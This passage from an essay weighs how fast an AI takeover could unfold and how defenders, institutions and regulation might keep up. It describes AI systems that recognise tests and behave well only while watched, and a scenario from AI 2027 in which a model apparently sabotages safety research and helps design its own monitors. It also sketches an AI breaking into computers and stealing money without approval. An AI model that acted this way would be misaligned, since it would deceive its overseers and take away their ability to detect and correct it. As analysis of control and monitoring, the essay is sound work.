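Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws, and they gain an advantage if hacking comes first, because governments will then face its dangers before those of AI-designed weapons. Astral Codex Ten expresses hope that regulation will be in place by the time those weapons arrive. The advantage depends on having enough time between the two to pass and enforce laws. It also depends on defenders using early warnings to make repairs, and the pace of patching in 2026 is not encouraging.

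The defenders' most important problem may be to find out whether their own AI is working against them. Here the four questions give a surprising result:

- The company owns the AI and can record everything it computes, but can't yet read most of what it records.
- A trial costs little. The company can put a copy in a staged situation, watch what it does, erase its memory and try again.
- There is no reliable automatic check. A program can tell whether code works, but not whether an AI is sincere.
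- Results may not carry over, because a capable AI can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Detecting a disloyal AI is therefore digital work, but it lacks two of the features that make other digital work easy to speed up. *AI 2027* describes how detection might fail. An older model detects that the newest one does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to its workings, as if the noise were interfering with sabotage. Other detectors also raise alarms, but they have raised false alarms before. A committee of company and government representatives reviews the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using the AI.

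Better AI could improve these checks, but developers would have to decide how far to trust the AI systems that helped build them. In the scenario, the suspect model's successor designs much of the monitoring system. Keeping older models as independent monitors avoids part of this problem, although those models may not understand what the newer one is doing.

### Slow institutions

A third view is that human and organisational change matters more than either information or computation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. A hospital has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and satisfy regulators, however good the software is. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute),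 an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as "normal" technologies even though they transformed society.

Suppose the plan in the 1,000-day example also needs 400 days of permits, contracts and negotiation. After AI cuts the other work to 353 days, the plan still takes 753 days, more than half of them spent waiting for people to agree.

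Forethought expects competition to shorten such waits, because once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, the others can't hold out for long. It also gives an example of how bargaining could fail. Three companies that supply the sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year and hold data that an AI company wants. If all three sell, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, so the third company can demand the $4 that its data would add. Each company therefore wants to sell last, and the deal may fall through even though all of them could gain. Making the AI more technically able would not remove that incentive, though a clever negotiator might design a contract that did.

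The institutional view is more convincing about economic growth than about takeover, because an AI can break into computers and steal money without anyone's approval. Institutions can delay the steps that need someone's consent, such as building factories, running clinical trials or connecting to military systems. These steps make up most of the later part of *AI 2027*, where governments waive the rules in special economic zones because they fear losing the race. Even so, new medicines in the scenario still have to go through the American drug regulator, at a pace *AI 2027* calls "excruciatingly slow".

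Slow institutions also delay defence. A government that takes two years to approve a new AI system for its networks may take just as long to replace one that has become dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues call for reform as well as patience, and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Backup controls and staff who can run a power station by hand would help against even an unforeseen attack. But building resilience is slow physical and organisational work, so it would have to begin before the fast digital steps of a takeover.
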